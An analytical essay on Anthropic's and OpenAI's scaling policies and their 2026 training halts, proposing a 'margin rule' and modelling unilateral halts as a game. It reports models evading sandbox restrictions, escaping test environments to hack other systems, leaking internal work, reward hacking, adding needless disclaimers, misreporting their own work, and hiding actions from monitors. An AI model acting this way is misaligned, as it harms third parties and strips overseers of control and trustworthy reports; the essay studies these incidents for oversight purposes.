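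Anthropic's current trigger also has two parts. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings gains equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at double the rate brings gains equivalent to 81 times as much.

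Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems. It will also assess its models' alignment, run ambitious security projects and publish the results for outside review. These measures are useful, and several would help build the evidence for a margin, but the plan does not require Anthropic to stop if an assessment goes badly. The company clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses.

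Anthropic's determination in November 2026 that it had met the threshold required more reporting and review, but not a halt.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The 2025 policy was much closer to the margin rule. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". To continue under its existing safeguards, the company had to show that a model was well below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

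This put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic applied the same reasoning in May 2025, when it strengthened its protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it had run a large trial and still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This suggests that a company can act without first establishing that a risk is high. But Anthropic only had to add safeguards, which is far easier than halting work on its next model.

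Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company would have to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and use evidence about capabilities, alignment and safeguards to explain how it had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. A second threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, would probably have required another such case, along with protection against theft by foreign states.

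The policy was less clear about what would happen if the affirmative case about misalignment failed. The clause that spelled out a pause in training concerned security. If a model in training became capable enough to need stronger protection against theft, Anthropic would pause until that protection was ready. It could then resume, even if its deployment safeguards were incomplete. No clause was this precise about a failed affirmative case, so a halt would have had to follow from the general pledge.

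A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund note that the first version of the policy had a narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

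Anthropic never had to produce the affirmative case. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first research threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which removed that threshold, the promise of an affirmative case and the pledge to pause.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its strongest demands are among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

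Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025, led the rewrite. He wanted these frameworks to make companies build safeguards sooner and to give governments something to copy, and he says he never saw a voluntary pause as a main purpose. By the time of the rewrite, he thought the old policy was doing harm. Its higher thresholds implied protection against the most capable states, which he believed Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company, and he felt enormous pressure to find that models had not. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he disliked relying on its ability to resist that pressure.

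He also describes a grey zone in which a developer can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. He expects developers to spend a long time there, and a company that halted there would have little evidence to persuade anyone else. This is a serious practical objection to the margin rule, which would require a halt throughout the grey zone. It is weaker as an argument about risk, because the evidence that would convince outsiders may arrive only after a false pass, when a halt could be too late.

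Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They describe three choices. Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind when it had to honour it. It could keep the pledge and then use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and offer more transparency. They prefer the last, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

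They also list what was lost. Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies may weaken their promises without adding anything in return. A report disclosing a high risk will not alarm governments the way a pause would. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors lacked them. It now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

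Critics replied that the policy's purpose was to make "if-then" commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic went back on commitments that people had relied on for important decisions. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic staff had described the policy as binding. Another objected to dividing developers into cautious and incautious ones, arguing that a developer that keeps pace with a reckless one is no longer being cautious. In a second post with the same title, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

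The critics are right that Anthropic gave up something it had encouraged people to count on. Its summary of the 2025 policy stated the commitment without the exception, which appeared in a footnote on page 13. Their case is weaker if they mean that the promise was unconditional. Anthropic did not claim that the exception had come into force, and it writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and the others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky thought waiting to change the policy would be worse, because a last-minute change would have looked like abandoning a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

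A fourth choice was to drop the promise to pause but keep the affirmative case. Competition is a reason not to halt alone, but a company with competitors can still write down whether it can show that its models are well enough aligned. Karnofsky might object that a document written to prove a set conclusion invites distortion, and he prefers reports that describe the risk. But the pressure he felt came from the consequences of a bad result. Without the pause, a failed case would have embarrassed Anthropic, and he considers embarrassment a useful incentive elsewhere in the new policy. Anthropic's risk reports may cover some of the same ground, but the company no longer has to meet a standard and admit it if it falls short.

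### Why the triggers were hard to apply

In the method Karnofsky described, developers mostly test models on tasks that are easier than helping someone build a weapon, because testing for that ability directly would be dangerous. A model that fails the easier task almost certainly cannot do the harder one. But a model that passes might be close to the danger level or far below it, so the tests stop being informative once models start to pass.

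Anthropic ran into this limit with its thresholds for AI research. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company could conclude that the model had not reached them. As models improved, this shortcut stopped being useful, as did Anthropic's best task-based tests. The company then had to rely more on judgement, where the pressure Karnofsky described would do the most damage.

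The thresholds also proved ambiguous. The 2025 policy defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, within one year. To quantify this, Anthropic multiplied yearly growth in computing power (4.2 times), in the efficiency of algorithms (2.8) and in improvements made after initial training (3). The result was about 35 times a year, and squaring it to represent two years gave a threshold of roughly 1,000. The last figure was an informal estimate, and using 2 or 4 instead of 3 would have made the threshold about 550 or 2,200.

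Version 3.0 kept the threshold of two years' progress in one, but readers could take this to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. METR's poll of Anthropic's staff showed that Anthropic would have been far past the threshold if it meant productivity, but only borderline if it meant progress. Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant progress.

Even the clearer definition needs a baseline that nobody can observe. The company has to compare the current rate of progress with the rate it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. METR's range for the acceleration ran from below a doubling to above it, so the best outside measurement did not establish whether the rate had doubled.

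Anthropic once set a numerical safety margin and could not measure it. The first version of its policy called for a buffer between a tested model and the danger level, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its tests had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It replaced the number with a general requirement that models be far enough from the danger level. A developer adopting the margin rule should expect more difficulty, because Anthropic's margin concerned capabilities, which a model will often display if asked, while a misaligned model may have reasons to hide its faults.

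### Applying commitments retroactively

One response to moving thresholds is to apply if-then commitments retroactively. A developer would ask which warning signs people would have agreed on several years ago and which safeguards they would have demanded, then act as though it had made that promise. If nobody can say what the safeguards should be, it would pause until someone can. This approach is appealing because people set more honest limits before they have a valuable model to lose.

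Anthropic's case requires less guesswork because its earlier commitment was written down. The threshold it met in November 2026 resembles the old one for dramatic acceleration, but the two measure progress differently, so meeting the new one does not prove that it met the old one. If it did meet the old threshold, the 2025 policy called for protection against theft by foreign states and, very likely, an affirmative case about misalignment. Karnofsky thought the security requirement alone could take years to meet. Applied retroactively, the old policy would therefore probably have halted Anthropic's work on more capable models.

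But old promises can be mistaken. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint, saying that the levels it had chosen did not justify those safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was a sound correction or a convenient excuse. A retroactive rule would have blocked the change either way, imposing needless safeguards if the correction was sound.

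A better version would keep an old threshold in force until people with no stake in the company accept the reason for changing it. Version 3.0 might have partly passed this test, since Williams and Freund largely agreed with Anthropic's argument about competitors. That argument justifies dropping the unilateral pause, but gives much less reason to drop the affirmative case.

### How close the frameworks come to a margin rule

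None of these frameworks contains a margin rule. Anthropic's 2025 policy had more parts of one than the others, since it put the burden of proof on the company and asked for evidence about alignment. But it did not define an "acceptable" level of risk, require any surplus above it, or repeat the test before each successor. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a clearer halt, triggered by a capability and ended by new safeguards. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases come closer to a margin rule than that framework did, because they set thresholds that block further work.

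The best description of the evidence needed is now in the nonbinding part of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic warns there that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their safety. It recommends that, once research is largely automated, developers make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals "or are otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm", and consider whether AI systems have tampered with key evidence. This is a demanding standard, but the second option would let a developer rely on containment, which does not stop model N from passing its faults to N+1.

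Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a "safety margin" for uncertainty. But the companies define the acceptable level themselves, and the margin applies to risk as a whole rather than to alignment specifically.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made two statements that place the burden of proof differently. On 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, he promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and will stay under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Taken literally, this commits Anthropic to wait until it has shown that its systems are safe. In *We Must Pace the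 Frontier, Part 2*, however, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that version, work continues unless that belief changes. The essay also proposes legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, which would apply to every developer.

The easiest clause to turn into a margin rule is the old affirmative case. Anthropic could restore it in a form like this:

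*Before a model does much of the work of building its successor, we will present a case that the chance of its being below the alignment threshold is less than 2%. The case will allow for errors that our tests share and for the possibility that the model has influenced the evidence. Independent reviewers will judge it. Unless they accept it, work on the successor will stop. We will then state what risks the halt creates, what evidence would end it, and when we will review it.*

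The 2% figure is only an example. Most of the changes to the old clause are small. They replace "acceptable" with a number, take the final decision away from the chief executive, and require a halt if the case fails. The larger change is that the clause applies to every successor, so one good result would not permit a whole chain of them.

A company that signed this today would have to halt as soon as the clause applied, because no present method could support the 2%. It would also have to decide whether to keep the old footnote on competitors. Keeping it would mean that a single reckless rival could release the company from the rule, but removing it would commit the company to halting even while that rival moved ahead.

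## What developers did when they halted in 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has signed a clause like that, but both stopped parts of their work several times in 2026. These halts are the closest anyone has come to a trial of the margin rule. Each halt covered particular models or kinds of work while other research continued. Most began after a model had done something its developer did not want.

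### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture in geometry by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and some of its staff were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models gave up when they ran into a restriction on their computing environment, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Once, it found a way round after about an hour and published work that it was supposed to share only inside the company. OpenAI withdrew the work quickly, but other people had already seen it and built on it.

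OpenAI paused access to the model but did not give the date or cost of the pause. It then wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. After the replay of past failures described earlier, OpenAI restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards.

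By the margin rule, this was the best of OpenAI's restarts, because the company repaired the model as well as its surroundings. The standard was still fairly low. In one of the replayed cases that the monitor missed, the model had tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources, without good reason. OpenAI rated this as low severity. That may have been right, but a developer that had to demonstrate a margin would need to explain why a model that still does this is well above the alignment threshold.

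### The summer pause and the held run

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

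OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives a second reason for slowing down. Early evidence suggested that the forthcoming Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of jobs to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment work first.

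OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It said it was using smaller runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This is very close to the margin rule, because the company treated a lack of evidence as a reason to wait.

The run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that new safety and security requirements were in place. It described the pause as time to set higher safety and security standards for the training environment, but did not say what alignment evidence had been missing in mid-August or whether OpenAI had since found it.

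The post reports alignment tests of Astra, but the held run was for future versions of Astra. For one test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July attack and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had just refused an action. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports a similar test to the first, in which Sol's rate was 48% and Astra's was again zero, so the exact figure for Sol deserves little weight.

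Testing Astra was reasonable, since the model that the held run would produce did not exist yet. But OpenAI was testing for a kind of misbehaviour it already knew about, and its post does not give the number of tests. If it ran 100, the rule of three would only put Astra's true rate of that misbehaviour below about 3%. OpenAI also says it strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds" during the pause, but does not give the thresholds. The smaller runs may have produced better evidence that the company has not published. In what it has published, OpenAI's stated reason for restarting was a safer training environment, and it made a much weaker case that the next model would be well aligned.

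### The September pause

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The pause ended on 1 October, as the company disclosed three weeks later.

OpenAI's reasons for ending the pause were again about containment. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, so it had not stopped using agents altogether. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It reported finding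 no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it.

The halt was productive because the company learned of weaknesses and repaired them in less than two weeks. The chance to do this gives a halt its option value. The company's conclusion is more modest than it may sound, because it does not rule out agents finding a difficult route out, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

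On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported on a pilot review they carried out earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

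None of the published reasons for the October restart concerned how well aligned the models were. A developer could accept all of them and still not know whether the model that had gotten onto the internet would pass on its tendency to do so to a successor.

### A model that failed its alignment tests

At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company described this as separate from the pause, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

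Here OpenAI acted on test results before the public had used the model, which is a good sign about its tests. But it stopped only a release, and it hopes to train the same base model (the model before reinforcement learning) further and build later versions of GPT-6 from it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the faults came only from reinforcement learning. Going back to the base model is a sensible way to remove them if they did, but later versions could have the same faults if the base model contributed to them.

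Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right, since a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a badly aligned one. However, commercial motives give a developer reason to halt only over faults that customers would mind, and users might be very happy with a model that quietly put a fault into its successor's training data.

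GPT-6.1 Astra also shows the risk of relying on tests of one model to approve the next. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", but within the month a later version had done worse on two measures. Tests of Astra evidently did not establish how aligned its immediate successor would be. The decline does not show that Astra was below the alignment threshold, especially since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the later version's training Astra did. It is also unclear whether the run that OpenAI restarted in August produced that version.

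### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic's halts began earlier in the year and mostly concerned its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. A badly designed task can reward cheating, which developers call reward hacking. A model that learns to cheat on one task may try it elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company noticed Claude Mythos Preview, a model still in training, writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version saved before this behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the training environments. The paper adds that by spring, staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. In some runs, Anthropic had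 also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, but it did not freeze training. Staff rebuilt the checking process, flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

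The new process still missed some faulty environments, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. They continued to treat their environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was real, and they would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

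Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, and its own cybersecurity evaluations for a shorter time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By 31 August, both sets of evaluations and most reinforcement learning had resumed, with a new classifier to detect escape attempts. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review or a better classifier.

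Anthropic had a good reason to treat its training environments as an alignment problem. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad. The experiment supports the claim that rewarding cheating can produce wider misalignment, though Anthropic doesn't think rewarding cheating was the only cause of the incidents.

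The restart still relied largely on monitoring. A classifier can stop an escape attempt during training without removing the disposition that led to it. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a faulty task with no legitimate solution.

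### The delayed pretraining

The last halt of the year was announced on 30 November, when Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, explaining that it needed the time to protect the model's parameters from theft.

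Anthropic continued smaller research projects, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also reviewed its training data and environments, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. It had already found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If Anthropic is not satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

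This is the closest any company came to the margin rule in 2026, at least in form. Anthropic stopped before a new model existed, without waiting for something to go wrong, and will resume only when it thinks it is ready. But the delay was partly about theft, which has no bearing on whether a model will pass on faults. Anthropic also has not published the standard it will apply in January, so readers will not be able to tell whether the company met it or lowered it.

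Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. The pause comes at the same point as the margin rule's gate, between N and the work on N+1, and gives people time to study N, but N does not have to pass a test. In August, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks might be ample for studying a model that differs little from the last one but far too short for one that recognises when it is being tested.

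### Danger found and safety not shown

Most of the halts in 2026 began because someone had found a fault, and few because evidence of safety was missing.

| Halt | Reason for stopping | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview training, February | Fault found in training | Earlier version restored, environments changed |
| Anthropic, changes to environments, April | Faults found, and checks could not keep up | Environments repaired and certified |
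| OpenAI, long-running model, by July | Fault found in internal use | Model retrained, new tests and monitor |
| OpenAI, two-week training pause, July–August | Incident, and a possible critical cyber capability | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest run, until 28 August | The same, and too little evidence of alignment | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, evaluations and environments, August | Incidents | New classifier, stronger sandboxes |
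| OpenAI, frontier training and internal use, 20 September–1 October | Incident | Flaws fixed, better monitoring and shutdown |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra release, September | Failed alignment tests | Release cancelled, base model kept |
| Anthropic, pretraining, November–January | Higher standard not yet met | To be decided in January |

The GPT-6.1 Astra halt counts as a response to a known fault, because the model's tests found evidence of misalignment. A model with inconclusive results would have been a better test of the margin rule, but neither company has described cancelling a release for that reason. Missing assurance played some part in three halts: Anthropic's April freeze, OpenAI's held run and the delayed pretraining. Of these, only the delayed pretraining had no known fault or incident behind it.

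OpenAI's general promise follows the same pattern. In a later statement on AI-assisted research, it promised to slow or stop "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk". That leaves the burden of proof with whoever has to make the finding. The company went further when it held back its largest run, and writing the August standard into its rules would be a real change.

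The companies also found containment much easier to act on than alignment. Engineers can list the flaws in a sandbox, repair them, and send agents to attack it again. They have no comparable procedure for judging whether a model is aligned well enough, which helps explain why a halt prompted by both problems tends to end once containment is under control. This gives some support to people who doubt that a company would stay halted as long as the margin rule requires.

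### What the halts cost

Monitoring is the only cost for which OpenAI has published a figure. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model without changing its parameters. The overhead is a much smaller share of a company's total compute. If monitored inference made up 30% of that total, monitoring would add about 6%. This is a continuing cost of the safeguards, which OpenAI would incur whether or not it halted again.

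Developers have mostly described the burden of the halts in general terms. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei called Anthropic's delays in training and releasing models "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic gave more detail about the labour involved in its security drive, which began in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before resuming that work, and most had done so by early summer.

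Amodei measures the six-week delay against Anthropic's lead. He says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over a Chinese one. He thought an earlier decision to hold Mythos back from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes this and points out that Anthropic released other models on schedule in the two months before it went public.

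These claims are plausible, but nobody has published the figures needed to check them, and a company that wants credit for restraint has a reason to exaggerate its sacrifice. The prospectus is somewhat better evidence because false statements to investors carry legal risk. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", which describes a possible loss rather than a measured one.

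Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of how much investors thought the halt would cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Those purchases could have caused most of the rise.

Even good figures for lost revenue would not measure C, the whole loss from a false halt in the break-even rule. If customers switch to a rival's equally good model, the company that halted loses a sale, but the customers lose very little. The companies' statements are therefore some evidence of how hard it is for them to halt, but they are almost no help in estimating how much the rest of the world loses when they do.

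### Whether any of these halts was false

Nobody knows where the alignment threshold is, so people outside these companies cannot tell whether a system was already above it when its developer halted. The companies' own staff probably cannot tell either.

The incidents have not shown whether AI-built successors would correct their predecessors' faults or make them worse, which is what the threshold concerns. Stopping to deal with the incidents was still clearly justified, because a model that attacks other people's computers during a test has a serious fault. Waiting may not answer the question about successors either. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January and the new model turns out well, the delay may have removed a fault that would have spread, or there may have been nothing to remove, and the result would look the same. The quiet weeks after OpenAI's restart on 1 October are also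 ambiguous, because the effects of a false pass might not appear for several generations.

Outsiders can't easily confirm even the simpler facts about a halt. As Tech Trenches observes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Amodei says Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, independent reviewers with access similar to an employee's. They could check when a run stopped, what the company repaired, and whether it met its own standard before restarting. They would still need an estimate of the threshold to judge whether the halt had been necessary.

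## Halting when competitors continue

A developer that stops at a gate cannot make its competitors stop. Around the time Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If competitors will build AI-designed successors regardless, a company that halts alone may lose its lead without preventing anything.

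People often call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both halted. Conitzer heard the same comparison at the October event on recursive self-improvement, where some attendees rejected it, and he wrote down a small game to see when it holds.

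### When starting pays

Two developers each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to the other. Each start also does expected damage r to both of them. Conitzer begins by letting the damages add up, which gives a developer these payoffs:

| | Other starts | Other halts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Halt | −r | 0 |

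Starting beats halting by 1 − r in both columns, so a developer does better by starting whenever r is below 1, whatever it expects the other to do. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is negative once r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

| r | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | 0 each |
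| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | 0 each |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each |

At r = 1/4, both developers start and both are better off. At r = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both start and each loses 1/2, when each would have had 0 if neither had started. At r = 3/2, a developer that starts hurts itself more than it gains, so it should halt even if it cares nothing for the other. Conitzer thinks most people at the event would have put r much higher still.

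A developer's estimate of r depends on the same guesses as the break-even rule. With the toy example's 9% chance that N is below the alignment threshold, r is 3/2 if a false pass would harm the developer about 17 times as much as starting would benefit it, and 1/4 if the harm would be a little under three times the benefit.

In this version of the game, the other developer's choice does not change how much a developer gains or loses by starting. Companies that carry on often argue that the others will do it anyway, but here that is not a reason to start.

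### When a second start adds no damage

The argument is better if the damages overlap. Conitzer next supposes that recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it. One start then carries the whole risk and a second adds none. With r at 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | Other starts | Other halts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Halt | −3/2 | 0 |

There are now two stable outcomes, both developers halting or both starting, because neither gains by switching alone. A developer that halts while the other continues gives up its benefit without preventing the damage. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions.

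Conitzer prefers a story about two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the building is that flammable, a candle in either half would burn all of it down. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but if one neighbour lights candles every evening, the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in this position, and his best explanation is habit. The neighbours used to burn tiny, harmless candles, and they kept expecting each other to light candles after the shops began selling only large ones.

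In this version, each developer's better choice depends on how likely it thinks its competitor is to start. Call that probability q. Starting yields −1/2 whether or not the competitor starts, while halting yields −3/2 × q on average, so halting is better only if q is below 1/3. For any r above 1, the limit on q is 1 − 1/r. At r = 10 the limit is 90%, so a developer should still halt when it thinks there is an 80% chance that its competitor will start.

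One optimistic developer can lead a more pessimistic one to start too. A developer that believes r is 1/4 will start whatever its competitor does. If the competitor knows this, it does best by starting as well, even if it believes r is 3/2.

Conitzer expects the truth to lie between his two versions. Suppose a second start did half as much damage as the first. For r between 1 and 2, whether a developer should halt would then depend on what it expected the other to do. For r above 2, it should halt whatever the other did.

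How far the damages overlap depends on why chains of successors fail. If two developers each run an independent 9% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 17%, so the second start adds nearly as much risk as the first. That is roughly the assumption behind the margin rule, under which some systems are above the threshold and others below it. Developers that copy one another's training methods would share more of their faults, so a second start would add less risk. The overlap is greatest on Gillen's view that almost every chain will fail, because a second start adds little to a risk that is already close to certain. People who are more worried about these systems therefore have less reason to think that one company's halt will help, unless the others follow.

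### A developer that halts alone

The margin rule can require a developer to halt even when halting lowers its own payoff in the game, but the halt can still leave the world better off. Suppose that damages add up, r is 3/4 and the competitor starts. By halting, the developer gets −3/4 instead of −1/2, while the competitor gets 1/4 instead of −1/2. The competitor gains three times what the developer loses, and everyone else faces one dangerous project instead of two.

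If a competitor is already developing a successor and a second developer starting its own would add no damage, halting the second project prevents no damage by itself. The halt could still be worthwhile if it persuaded the competitor to stop, so an announced halt with a published standard is better than a quiet one.

A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead. A competitor going ahead is a good reason to proceed only to the extent that the damage from the two projects would overlap. A company that wants to keep such an exception should have to argue that the damage would overlap, not just point to the competitor.

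The game leaves out many things, most importantly the people outside the two companies. Conitzer counts only what the two developers gain and lose, so at r = 1/4 both are content to start, although outsiders might bear most of the damage and get little of the benefit. The break-even rule includes harm to outsiders in L, the loss from a false pass. A developer can therefore fail the margin rule even when neither company in the game has any reason to stop.

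In the game, the two developers are also equally dangerous, and neither can affect what the other does. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its unilateral pause depend on both assumptions being false, because it thinks careful companies in the lead can raise standards for the rest. In his November essay, Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that the strategy also draws others into racing towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if the safety standards at the top are still far too low. These effects work against each other, and neither side has measured them.

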